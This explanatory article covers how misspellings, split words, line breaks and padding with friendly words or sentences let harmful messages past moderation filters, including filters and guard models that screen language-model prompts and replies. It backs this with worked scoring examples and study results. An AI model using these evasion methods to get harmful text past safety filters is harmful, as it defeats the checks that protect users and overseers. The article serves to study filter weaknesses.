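# Simple text edits that get past content moderation filters

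## What does a moderation filter check?

A content moderation filter automatically decides whether a text may pass. Social networks run such filters on users' posts, and companies that offer language models run them on users' prompts and the models' replies. They use filters mainly because there is far more text than any staff could read. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study that tests commercial moderation software, reports 50 million tweets a day in 2010 and 500 million in 2020.

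Moderation filters can miss a harmful message after a trivial edit, such as a misspelling, an extra line break or a friendly phrase in front. An edit, which research papers call a perturbation, is a small change to a text's wording, spelling or layout that leaves its meaning recoverable. Edits can work because no filter checks meaning directly. A filter computes a result from characters or words, and that result usually, but not always, matches the meaning. The four main kinds of filter differ mostly in how much information they use.

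### Blocklists

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or word combinations that trigger a filter. The filter searches the text, as a string of characters, for each entry. An entry for "idiot" blocks both "You are an idiot" and a question about Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*. Combination rules are narrower. A rule that requires both "free" and "prize" can stop a nuisance advertisement but let through a message about free parking. The threshold is a number of matches, normally one, rather than a graded score.

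Lists of this sort are still in use. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits guard models and training-data filters, including a list of sexual vocabulary called Shutterstock, which removes any text containing a listed term, whatever the context. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose replies pass through dictionary checks and trained classifiers before users see them. Wang and colleagues found, based on companies' technical documents, that commercial moderation software typically combines a neural network with pre-defined rules. Baidu's, for example, uses a deep network and a huge list of banned words.

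Rules transfer well between subject areas, and customers can easily add their own. They do badly with anything not written into them, including sarcasm and spelling mistakes.

### Classifiers that add up word weights

A classifier is a trained model that gives a text a score for harmfulness. The simplest sort assigns a weight to each word. Training sets the weights: words that occur mostly in texts that people labelled abusive get positive weights, and words typical of harmless texts get negative weights or none. The filter splits the text into words, adds up their weights, and adds a constant, the bias, which fixes the score of a text with no telling words in it:

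$$s = b + \sum_i w_i \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here *s* is the score, *b* the bias and *w<sub>i</sub>* the weight of the *i*-th word. The formula on the right, the logistic function, squeezes the score into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. The filter blocks the text if *p* is above the threshold. (Many services report only a number between 0 and 1 and call that the score.)

Suppose a toy filter has a bias of −1, a weight of +4 for "idiot", and a weight of 0 for "you", "are" and "an". "You are an idiot" then scores −1 + 4 = 3, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.95. If the threshold is 0.5, the filter blocks the message. Without "idiot", the score drops to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the filter allows the rest of the sentence. Lowering the threshold helps only to a limited extent, because any threshold below 0.27 blocks every message made up of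 neutral words.

Wang and colleagues describe two real word-weight classifiers, research systems for detecting online harassment and hate speech. Both used TF-IDF, a measure that gives a word more weight when it is frequent in the text being checked and less when it is frequent across all texts. A support vector machine, a standard method for finding the boundary between two classes, then classified the text. According to Wang and colleagues, such models need less manual work than rules and handle unusual spelling and grammar better, but they often capture surface patterns instead of meaning. The best-known services now use neural networks, but it is still easiest to see why an edit works with a word-weight classifier, because anyone can redo the sum by hand.

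### Neural classifiers

A neural classifier also compares a score with a threshold, but it takes more steps to compute the score. The software first splits the text into tokens, the units the model processes, which can be words, parts of words, or characters. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts those numbers in successive layers based on the surrounding tokens. "Idiot" near "Dostoevsky" can therefore end up with different numbers from "idiot" after "you are an". The final step combines these numbers into one score per category.

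Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, built a small moderation filter called LeanGuard. It has 395 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and takes in at most 512 tokens. In one pass, it gives separate verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the model refused.

Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw, has been the usual reference point for moderating comments and posts. A website sends in a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the comment is toxic. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the model without a fixed vocabulary, because models that have one handle misspellings, emojis and deliberately disguised words poorly. The new model reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At every position,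 it scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends them according to their scores, so that it learns its own units of text from data.

They also reported deploying the new model. But *Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists Perspective as a set of small networks trained to copy BERT, an older language model with a fixed vocabulary. Both may be right, since the 2022 tests focused on languages for which Perspective had no production-quality model yet. So a published result "against Perspective" may not be about the byte-level version.

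According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026 and then close. Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests after February 2026 and offers no help with migration.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a web service that developers call from their programs, is still open and free. The current model, omni-moderation-latest, accepts text and images and covers thirteen categories, including harassment, the one most likely to cover an everyday insult. According to OpenAI's moderation guide, the endpoint returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Developers can act on the flags or set their own score thresholds. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need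 to recalibrate their thresholds.

OpenAI shut down its older text-only moderation models on 27 October 2025 and replaced them with omni-moderation, according to its *Deprecations*. As of mid-November 2026, it had announced no retirement date for omni-moderation. Evasion tests of the text-only models therefore apply to a system that nobody can query any more.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to judge whether a prompt or reply breaks a policy. It can take in the policy, the prompt and any reply, which is more than the other filters can. Like any language model, it produces its verdict as text, one token at a time. Some guard models also give the category of the violation, and some write out their reasoning before the verdict.

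Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) present the guard model of the games platform Roblox in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on more than 384,000 examples, keeping each dataset's own categories and definitions so that the model would learn to apply whatever policy it received. For example, talk about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for minors, and a classifier with fixed categories needs retraining to switch between those policies. OpenAI also has guard models, including gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which its *Changelog* dates to October 2025.

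A broad filter has the advantage of checking for subjects that narrower filters ignore. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* examined sentences that none of its four training-data filters had flagged. Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, judged some of these sentences unsafe, and 68.6 percent of those verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters is meant to detect. This figure does not establish that the verdicts were correct.

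The threshold is less obvious in a guard model. A developer can act on the model's verdict directly or compare the probability it assigned to "harmful" with a threshold. Na found this probability less useful when the guard reasons before giving its verdict. The probabilities then cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. Under a strict limit on false alarms, the reasoning guard caught far fewer harmful texts than LeanGuard did.

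Written reasoning is also weak evidence that a guard has examined a text more carefully. Na trained the same Llama base model on the same data with and without reasoning and measured F1, which combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had the guard regenerate its reasoning, the majority verdict changed on about 5 percent of inputs. These tests used public benchmarks rather than collections of edited text, so it is still unknown whether reasoning helps against edits such as misspellings. A reasoning guard needs roughly a hundred times the computation of LeanGuard, so companies have a strong reason to put a smaller guard in front of their models.

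### Where the filter sits, and who reads past it

A moderation filter can check a person's post before other people read it. With a language model, a filter can check the prompt before it reaches the target model, which is the model that would answer it, or check the model's reply. Wu and colleagues call these input moderation and output moderation, and they note that a filter can judge a reply alone or together with the prompt. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) compares four arrangements for a conversational service for customers: a filter on the prompt, a filter on the reply, filters on both, and a filter on the reply with a rewriting step.

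A post can also go through more than one filter without anyone planning it. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested language models as moderators of posts from the social network Bluesky. Companies that host models, including Microsoft Azure and Google, run their own content filters, and provider filters flagged some of the posts the researchers sent. The researchers counted each of those refusals as if the model had judged the post harmful.

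Since June 2026, developers using OpenAI's service have been able to request moderation scores for the prompt and the reply in the same call that produces the reply. The target model still answers as normal, so the developer's application has to check the scores before it shows anything. If the application streams the reply piece by piece, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete, when the user may have already read it.

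A filter's position determines whether the text it checks contains the user's edits. A filter on posts checks the same edited text that readers see. In a conversation with a language model, a filter can check the user's prompt or the model's reply. A misspelt prompt may get past a filter on prompts, but the model will usually reply in ordinary spelling, so a filter on replies can check text without the misspellings.

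In all these positions, an edit succeeds only if the filter fails to detect the meaning but the person or model receiving the text still understands it. Suppose the toy filter has no weight for "idoit". "You are an idoit" scores −1 and passes, but any reader still recognises the insult. "You are an xqzzt" also passes, but letting it through is not an error because it insults nobody. Wang and colleagues required each edited text in their tests to remain toxic and easy for a human to recognise. Automatic methods often fail this requirement. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44 percent of the test cases from the leading methods of the time had inconsistent meaning or faulty grammar.

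A language model can be much better at reading damaged text than the filter that screens its input, and text edits exploit this difference. Wu and colleagues argue that commercial filters are easy to evade because simple classifiers have limited ability, and they note that advanced target models can process text even in unusual encodings. The target model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter.

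### Counting the misses

For example, a filter might check 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages. If it blocks 80 of the harmful ones, the 20 it misses are false negatives. If it also blocks 5 of the harmless ones, those are false positives, and its false positive rate is 5 percent.

A tester then edits the harmful messages, and the filter misses 24 of the 80 it caught before. The evasion rate is the share of previously caught harmful texts that a filter misses after the edit, in this case 24 out of 80, or 30 percent. The calculation excludes the 20 messages the filter had already missed, because the edit did not cause those misses. If the filter still misses those 20, a tester who divides all misses by all 100 harmful messages gets 44 percent for the same filter and the same edit. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if both use the same denominator.

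An evasion rate also means little without the false positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything has an evasion rate of zero. Na says the usual practice in production is to fix a small false positive rate, set the threshold to match, and then measure how many harmful texts the filter still catches. Harmless texts can score high too. For example, OpenAI warns that a model's refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content the model declines to provide.

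### Cheap edits and automated search

A writer can make a simple text edit without seeing the filter's word list, weights or score. They only need a general idea, such as misspelling the rude word, and can reuse it in any number of messages. Wu and colleagues distinguish changes to the form of a prompt from changes to its meaning or setting, such as wrapping a request in a role-play. Simple text edits change the form, which Wu and colleagues describe as effective against rule-based filters.

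Automated search differs from simple text editing in that a program tries many changes, tests each on a filter or model, and keeps the ones that help, sometimes until the result looks like gibberish. The closest distinction Wu and colleagues draw is between static prompts, which don't use the target model's responses, and dynamic prompts, which an attacker refines after each response.

Results for program-tuned strings and simple edits should be interpreted separately. A tuned string shows how badly a filter can fail against someone with the patience and access to keep querying it, but the string may be useless against any other filter. If a simple edit works, anyone with a keyboard can use it on the first try.

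## Which cheap edits do people use?

MTTM, the 2023 study of commercial moderation software, began by counting the edits people make. Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 2,000 messages from four public collections: tweets, text messages from Grumbletext (a British forum where phone users complained about spam), comments from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive sentences from Chinese websites.

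Three annotators independently judged whether each message was toxic and whether the writer had deliberately altered it to get past a filter. By majority vote, they judged 1,476 messages toxic and found deliberate alterations in 121 of them, or about 8 percent.

### Eleven methods in 121 messages

Wang and colleagues sorted the alterations into eleven methods. The most common, at 36.4 percent, was the homophone, a replacement that sounds like the original word, such as "nite" for "night". Abbreviations followed at 15.7 percent, then translating a word into another language ("hola" for "hello") at 14.9 percent.

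Six methods change the characters inside a word. Writers added extra characters, as in "Hellooo" (13.2 percent), used look-alikes such as "1" for "l" (12.3 percent), or masked a letter with a symbol, as in "H\*llo" (7.4 percent). Less often, they built one character out of two, such as "VV" for "W" (5.0 percent), or swapped letters, as in "Waether" (4.1 percent). Least often, they replaced two letters with one that looks like the pair, such as "m" for "rn" (0.8 percent).

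Word splitting, as in "Hell o", made up 6.6 percent. The last method, at 2.5 percent, leaves the harmful words unchanged and surrounds them with harmless text. Wang and colleagues give the example of an advertisement in the middle of a sentence about a basketball player's sore knee.

These shares add up to 118.9 percent, which the paper does not explain. They correspond to about 144 alterations in 121 messages, so the most likely reason is that some messages contained more than one.

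A sample of 121 altered messages can show which edits are common, but it gives little information about rare ones. If the sample were random, the true share of homophones would probably lie between 28 and 45 percent, still well ahead of the rest. Harmless surrounding text appeared in three messages, so its true share could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 7 percent. An edit used in 1 percent of all altered messages would have had roughly a 30 percent chance of not appearing in the sample. People may therefore occasionally use line breaks, repeated words and deleted words, even though these are not among the eleven methods.

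The sources of the messages are a bigger problem than their number. *MTTM* took its tweets from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), which collected them by searching Twitter for terms on a list of hate speech. That search would miss a tweet whose writer had disguised every listed word, so the dataset probably contains too few disguised messages. The pilot also combines English and Chinese in one set of shares. Chinese has many words that sound alike, so homophones may be less dominant in English alone.

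The annotators also had to guess at motives, because users also abbreviate words for convenience, as Wang and colleagues note. The pilot does not record whether any of the 121 messages got past a filter. Wang and colleagues tested evasion separately with edits they generated themselves, and error rates varied widely between systems. Two annotators rated 1,100 of the generated sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for how likely real users were to make such an edit.

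### Edits seen elsewhere

Players of online games split text in a way that did not appear in the pilot. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded public chat in four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children, during 2024 and 2025. They converted the recordings into about 2 million lines of text from 105,214 players. They picked 94 players whose messages the filter had masked and read 12,612 messages to see what those players did next.

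The players spread a message over several lines, replaced letters with digits, used odd spellings and code words, and probed the filter to see what it would let through. They also refined their methods as they went. The study shows that people respond to a blocked message by changing its form, but it does not measure how common such behaviour is among players in general, because Kaushik and colleagues deliberately chose players whom the filter had caught.

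People also misspell words differently from the programs researchers use. Le, Yiran and colleagues (2023), in *CRYPTEXT*, built a database of more than 2 million words and spellings from human-written text, much of it from datasets of online abuse. They found that people stretch words ("dirrrty"), hyphenate them ("vac-cine"), and capitalize letters to add a second meaning ("democRATs"). Programs mostly swap, delete or replace characters by fixed rules. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that only 51.6 percent of the altered offensive words from one well-known program were in regular use on Reddit, and only 7.1 percent appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. Tests with generated misspellings may therefore measure edits that few people make.

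*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech filters, is based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people who deal with online hate at 16 British, German and American NGOs. Most of them had been targets of online hate themselves. Five of the 29 tests cover spelling changes: swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces between words, added spaces between letters, and digits in place of letters.

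Such a list has to change for some languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) had to adapt the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, which do not use the Latin alphabet, and it has two fewer spelling tests for Mandarin. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version for Southeast Asia, keeps spelling tests for Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese.

People also hide text in pictures. In a second pilot, for *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023), the MTTM group found 240 deliberately altered toxic images among 5,000. The most common method, at 46.3 percent, was scribbling over the picture. A filter must extract this text from the image before classifying it, a step that edited text doesn't require.

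### A catalogue built for testing

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software tool rather than what users do. The tool applies one small edit at a time to a prompt so researchers can test whether a language model's answer changes when the meaning stays the same. It contains 68 edits in 11 families, including one that returns the text unchanged for comparison. Tran designed it to test language models, not moderation filters.

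Several families of edits in *perturber* overlap with the MTTM pilot. The word family includes typos, stretched words, and split and merged words. The character family includes look-alike letters, digits in place of letters, and missing vowels. Homophones were the largest group in the pilot but are only a small part of *perturber*, where they appear as sound-based typos and mix-ups such as "their" for "there".

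Other families cover changes that the pilot did not find. Formatting edits break lines at a fixed width and double the spaces, and padding edits put blank lines, spaces or quotation marks around the text. An edit in the word family drops common words such as "the" but keeps negations, since deleting "not" would reverse the meaning. Context edits put a phrase before the text, such as a line about how eager the writer is for an answer. Tran lists no edits that repeat a whole word.

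Tran marks eight edits as out of scope because they add hidden instructions or otherwise change the task. They include the whole "adversarial" family, which hides instructions for the model from people, for example in invisible characters. Researchers can still use these edits for defensive testing. Look-alike letters remain in scope, even though fraudsters also use them, because the reader sees the same message with nothing added.

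To check whether the edits preserved meaning, Tran had a language model compare texts before and after each edit. The model rated the meaning unchanged in every formatting and padding case and in 74 percent of the word-level cases. Edits that added a phrase in front scored low because the model often treated the addition as a change to the message. The average rate of unchanged meaning was 67 percent for edits in scope and 15 percent for those out of scope. The test used only six original texts, so these figures are a rough check on the catalogue and can't be used to rank individual edits.

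### Seven simple edits

Readers have to be able to undo an edit, and some edits are much harder to undo than others. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) study algospeak, wording that people alter to get past automatic moderation while keeping it understandable to other people. They used seven strategies to alter 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, changing up to about half the words in each, and then asked language models to restore the original words.

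One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, restored most words that had only been respelled, by sound or otherwise, however many words in the sentence were altered. When a sentence contained a single unfamiliar code word, the model succeeded in only 40 percent of cases. The experiment tested models, and people who share a slang would do better with its code words. Still, understanding a code word, a word in another language or an unfamiliar abbreviation requires knowledge from outside the text. A reader can undo the following seven edits using little more than the text itself.

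| Edit | What changes in the text | Which assumption of the filter it tests | What the reader must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase before | Harmless words come first | A friendly opening does not change the verdict on the rest | Read past the opening |
| Phrase after | Harmless words come last | A harmless ending does not make up for what came earlier | Notice that the ending takes nothing back |
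| Line feed | A new line starts inside a phrase or word | Words that belong together are on the same line | Read on across the break |
| Added or missing space | A word comes apart, or two words run together | Spaces show where words begin and end | Join the pieces or separate the words |
| Misspelling or look-alike letter | Characters in a word change, move or disappear | A word always consists of the same characters | Recognise the word by its look, its sound or the context |
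| Repeated word | A word appears more often than the sentence needs | Extra copies do not change the verdict | Skip the copies |
| Removed word | A word that the sentence can do without disappears | A harmful phrase arrives complete | Fill the gap |

One edit adds a phrase, such as a compliment, before the message, as in "Lovely photos! You are an idiot." The insult is still intact, and the recipient is unlikely to miss it. Wang and colleagues' edit, which surrounds the message with other text, is a longer version of this one.

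The added phrase can also follow the insult, as in "You are an idiot. See you at practice on Tuesday." Wang and colleagues treat additions before and after the message as one method, but they are worth testing separately because a filter may weigh the beginning and end of a text differently.

A line feed is the character that starts a new line. Someone can put "You are an" on one line and "idiot" on the next, or break the line inside "idiot". The Roblox players did something similar, but in chat each line can be a separate message, so a filter that checks messages one at a time doesn't process the whole sentence.

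People add a space to turn "idiot" into "id iot", or remove one to turn "an idiot" into "anidiot". Both also occur as ordinary typos. The MTTM pilot has a category for splitting words but none for joining them, while *HateCheck* and *perturber* include both.

This row includes misspellings ("idoit"), look-alike characters ("1diot"), masked letters ("idi\*t") and stretched letters ("idiooot"). If homophones count as respellings, it covers about two thirds of the alterations in the MTTM pilot, far more than any other row.

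Someone can repeat the insulting word ("You are an idiot idiot idiot") or a harmless one ("You are are are an idiot"). The pilot, the Roblox study and *CRYPTEXT* do not list repeated words among the ways people get past filters. People do repeat letters, but unlike repeating a whole word, that changes the spelling.

Removing "are an" from "You are an idiot" counts as an edit because "You idiot" is just as rude, but removing "idiot" doesn't count because no insult is left. Similarly, the advertisement "Claim your free prize today" works just as well without "today", but without "prize" the reader no longer knows what is on offer.

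### Who makes these edits, and why

Simple edits suit spammers well because strangers have to understand their messages, which rules out private code. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which spammers added noise to their messages to make detection less effective, and two of the pilot's four collections came from places where spam was a problem.

People who post abuse have a narrower audience, sometimes a single person. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which Chinese users replaced toxic words with visually similar ones and Indian users mixed Hindi and English. Abusive posters may also choose odd spellings for effect. Le and colleagues often found hyphenated names of religions and nationalities in bullying and racist posts. They describe spellings such as "democRATs" as a way to emphasise an opinion, and people who write this way may not be thinking about a filter.

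Altered spellings tend to occur in more hostile posts. When Le and colleagues searched Twitter for "vaccine" in November 2021, 46 percent of the tweets they found were negative. When they added altered spellings to the search, the figure rose to 61 percent. People could have altered the spellings for emphasis or to evade filters, and this result doesn't show which.

There is less evidence about people avoiding political censorship. Le and colleagues name avoiding platforms' censorship as a motive, but their example is a disguised spelling of "suicide", a sensitive word rather than a political one. The DePaulia's *Dodging the algorithm* says many TikTok users have censored themselves more carefully since US investors took control of the app in January 2026, because of closer scrutiny and political pressure. It is an opinion column in a student newspaper, so it shows that some users are worried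 about this but not how many have changed their spelling as a result.

Ordinary users have a good reason to edit harmless posts, because filters block some of them. Röttger and colleagues interviewed NGO employees, several of whom worried that filters catch people who quote hate speech to condemn it. Yates (2024) interviewed the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun for *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*. Calhoun uses "linguistic self-censorship" for the inventive wording people adopt when an algorithm may wrongly classify their posts as offensive.

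News organisations also disguise words. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team therefore writes sensitive words with symbols, numbers and asterisks. It avoids euphemisms, which can be specific to one language, culture or group. Deutsche Welle works in 32 languages, and more readers can work out a respelled word than a euphemism.

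Some of this editing may be unnecessary. According to The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), users can't tell whether a post failed because an algorithm suppressed it over a word or because the video was bad. Many censor themselves as a precaution, and some avoid certain subjects altogether.

This mix of motives makes altered words hard to interpret. Le and colleagues suggest that moderation software could treat altered spellings as a possible sign of hostile intent, especially in offensive or controversial posts. Deutsche Welle's asterisks would also count as such a sign, and a filter that gave it much weight would wrongly flag more people who changed their spelling only because of earlier false positives.

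## Why can harmless added text hide a harmful message?

"Lovely photos! You are an idiot" is as rude as "You are an idiot", yet a filter may score the longer message as much less harmful. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to an asymmetry between harmful and harmless text. Adding hateful words to an ordinary message makes it hateful, but adding ordinary words to a hateful message usually leaves it hateful. A classifier doesn't account for this asymmetry because it weighs the evidence for each class across the whole text, so friendly words count toward the harmless class even if they have nothing to do with the insult.

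For most sorting tasks, it is right to classify a text by what most of it is about. An article with one paragraph about the weather and twenty about football belongs on the sports pages. But one hateful sentence is enough to make a message hateful. Gröndahl and colleagues describe this difference as prevalence versus presence.

A single strong word can outweigh a few friendly ones. Adding a curse word to "You are great" raised Perspective's score from 0.03 to 0.82, although the new sentence was still a compliment. But nothing in a classifier guarantees that a strong word will also outweigh thirty friendly ones.

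Surrounding text does sometimes make a harmful phrase acceptable. "My boss called me an idiot" reports an insult, and people quote hate speech in order to condemn it. A filter that ignored all surrounding text would block both. It needs to use only the surrounding words that change what the harmful phrase does, and simple ways of combining evidence can't distinguish those words from the rest.

### Filters that add up words

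The toy filter has a bias of −1 and a weight of +4 for "idiot", so "You are an idiot" scores 3. Suppose it also has a weight of −0.8 for each of the words "lovely", "photos", "wonderful" and "garden", because they occurred mostly in harmless comments during training. "Lovely photos, wonderful garden! You are an idiot" then scores

$$s = -1 + 4 + 4 \times (-0.8) = -0.2$$

The probability falls from 0.95 to 0.45, so the message passes a filter with a threshold of 0.5. Three friendly words would leave the score at 0.6 and the probability at 0.65, which is still above the threshold. The friendly words can go anywhere in the message because the score is a sum, which is the same in any order.

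To get a message past this kind of filter by adding text, the writer has to find words with negative weights, usually without knowing what the weights are. Adding a thousand words with a weight of zero leaves the score at 3, and adding words with positive weights raises it.

Senders of spam had this problem long before anyone tested hate speech classifiers for it. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), studied spammers' habit of adding words typical of legitimate email. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. Both filters add up weights and compare the total with a threshold. In one of them, a naive Bayes filter, the weight of a word is

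$$w = \log\frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

A word ten times as common in legitimate email as in spam therefore has a weight of about −2.3. The other filter used maximum entropy, which here is the same logistic formula the toy filter uses.

Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam past a filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers already used them as padding and they had become a slight sign of spam. Common English words worked, but it took about 850 to 2,100 of them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list, 112 were enough for the naive Bayes filter and 149 for the maximum entropy filter. If the sender could test messages on the filter first, 30 words were enough for either.

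The figures for senders without test access are extrapolations from average word weights, not counts of messages that got through. Lowd and Meek also set the filters to block 10 percent of legitimate email, a high rate that they attribute partly to volunteers' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5 percent, the filters were more vulnerable. Blocking less legitimate email means raising the threshold, so a spam message doesn't have to lower its score as much to get through.

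The maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, but its word weights were more extreme. Its single most helpful word supplied 63 percent of the score reduction that a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13 percent for naive Bayes. A filter's accuracy on unedited text is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles added words.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), a review of the spam studies, reports that random or common words were ineffective against naive Bayes. That is a fair summary only for senders who choose words blindly. The review also describes a proposal to ignore common words, which would give them a weight of zero so they could not lower the sum.

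### Seven hate speech classifiers

Gröndahl and colleagues applied the spammers' idea to hate speech. They rebuilt seven classifiers from earlier research, two that used short runs of characters and five that used words. Some were simple weighted sums, and others were neural networks common at the time (CNN+GRU and LSTM). The researchers then added between 10 and 50 random words to the end of every hateful text in the test data. These words came either from a list of common English words or from words common in the non-hateful training data.

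The study reports F1 scores for the hateful class rather than evasion rates, but it is possible to work out how many fewer hateful texts each classifier caught. Only hateful texts changed, so the number of false positives stayed the same. In that case, the number of hateful texts caught is proportional to

$$\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

When F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.48, this expression falls from 0.60 to 0.32, so the classifier catches about 47 percent fewer hateful texts. The last column of the table gives this drop for common words, then for words from the training data.

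| Classifier | Training texts | F1 before | F1 with common words | F1 with non-hateful training words | Drop in hateful texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 47% / 49% |
| Simple neural network, characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 44% / 47% |
| CNN+GRU, words | Tweets, hateful or not | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 93% / 98% |
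| CNN+GRU, words | Tweets, racist or sexist or neither | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 23% / 46% |
| CNN+GRU, words | Tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 81% / 86% |
| LSTM, words | Tweets, racist or sexist or neither | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 71% / 85% |
| Logistic regression, words | Tweets, hateful, offensive or neither | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 5% / 13% |

Knowing the training data made the attack more effective, but common words alone caused much of the drop in detection. The classifier in the last row was hardly affected, for a reason that supports the explanation by asymmetry. It had three classes, and most of its non-hateful training tweets were offensive. Ordinary words are not typical of offensive tweets, so adding them did little to move a hateful tweet into that class. The CNN+GRU classifier in the third row was trained on the same tweets, with the offensive and ordinary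 ones merged into a single class, and it lost nearly all its ability to detect hateful tweets. The two classifiers also differ in design, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

The character-based classifiers performed far better than the others on altered spelling and spacing, but they had no comparable protection against added words. Added words reduced their performance less than that of most word-based classifiers, though that may be because the texts differed in length. The Wikipedia comments averaged 84 words and the tweets about 20, so the same addition made up a much larger share of a tweet.

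Gröndahl and colleagues assumed that readers would notice where the extra words began but did not test this on people. Thirty random words after a one-line insult would look strange, even if the insult was still clear. Training on padded examples restored most of the lost performance in six of the seven classifiers.

### A short insult among friendly words

By 2023, the usual classifiers were larger neural networks, trained first on a great deal of general text and then to recognise abuse. In *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) tested 14 publicly available classifiers of this kind with the sentence "I hate you", or a slightly ruder version if a classifier did not flag the first. They added words rated strongly positive in a sentiment dictionary, one at a time.

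Adding nine words brought almost every classifier's score below 0.5. The score of a classifier based on BERT fell from 0.95 to 0.30, and that of one based on a similar model, ELECTRA, fell from 0.90 to 0.06 after three words. Adding words before the insult worked slightly less well than adding them after it. Labelling the added words as text for a bot made little difference, although a human reader would know from the label exactly which part to ignore.

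There were exceptions. One classifier needed 23 words, and another still flagged the insult after 252 words, when its input was full.

The scores fell less smoothly than in the toy filter. One classifier's score stayed at 1.00 through seven added words, dropped to 0.03 with the eighth and rose to 0.59 with the ninth. Fixed word weights could produce this only if two words with extreme weights happened to be added in a row. The words probably affected one another inside the network instead. Summing word weights explains why friendly words tend to lower a score, but we can't use it to predict how many words it will take to lower a neural classifier's score.

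Whole sentences had a stronger effect than separate words. Adding one friendly sentence of at least 100 characters lowered the score from 0.999 to 0.002 on the classifier that had needed 23 separate words. Berezin and colleagues tried sentences because a string of unconnected words is easy to detect.

They also describe Perspective as vulnerable, but in their own figures its score stayed above the usual threshold, starting at 0.90 with one added word and levelling off at about 0.85 between 10 and 16 words. Scores from OpenAI's two text-only moderation models, both now defunct, fell further. Between one and sixteen added words, the stable version's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.27 and the latest version's from 0.95 to 0.72.

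A three-word insult is also unusually easy to outweigh. When Berezin and colleagues tested a dataset of toxic comments instead of a single sentence, adding 50 words lowered a classifier's F1 only from 0.80 to 0.79, though adding 15 sentences lowered it to 0.44. The large effect on "I hate you" therefore doesn't show how often abuse in general would evade a filter, at least when the added text is a list of words.

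### Averages and maximums

Many systems score a text in pieces and then combine the results, and the way they combine them can matter more than the scores themselves. Take a filter that scores each sentence separately, with higher numbers meaning more harmful. One harmful sentence scores 8 and each of *k* harmless sentences scores −4. The average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{8-4k}{1+k} = -4 + \frac{12}{1+k}$$

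| Harmless sentences added | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | −1.6 | 8 |
| 8 | −2.7 | 8 |
| 100 | −3.9 | 8 |

If the filter blocks texts that score above 0, adding two harmless sentences is enough to get the harmful one through. When the filter averages sentence scores instead of adding them, even ordinary text can hide the harmful message, because each extra sentence increases the number the filter divides by. The highest sentence score stays at 8 no matter how many harmless sentences are added.

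Scoring a text by its highest-scoring sentence makes false positives more likely as the text gets longer. If each harmless sentence has a 1 percent chance of scoring above the threshold, and the mistakes are independent, a harmless text of 20 sentences has an 18 percent chance of being flagged. Scoring sentences separately also ignores context, so a filter can flag a quotation that the next sentence condemns.

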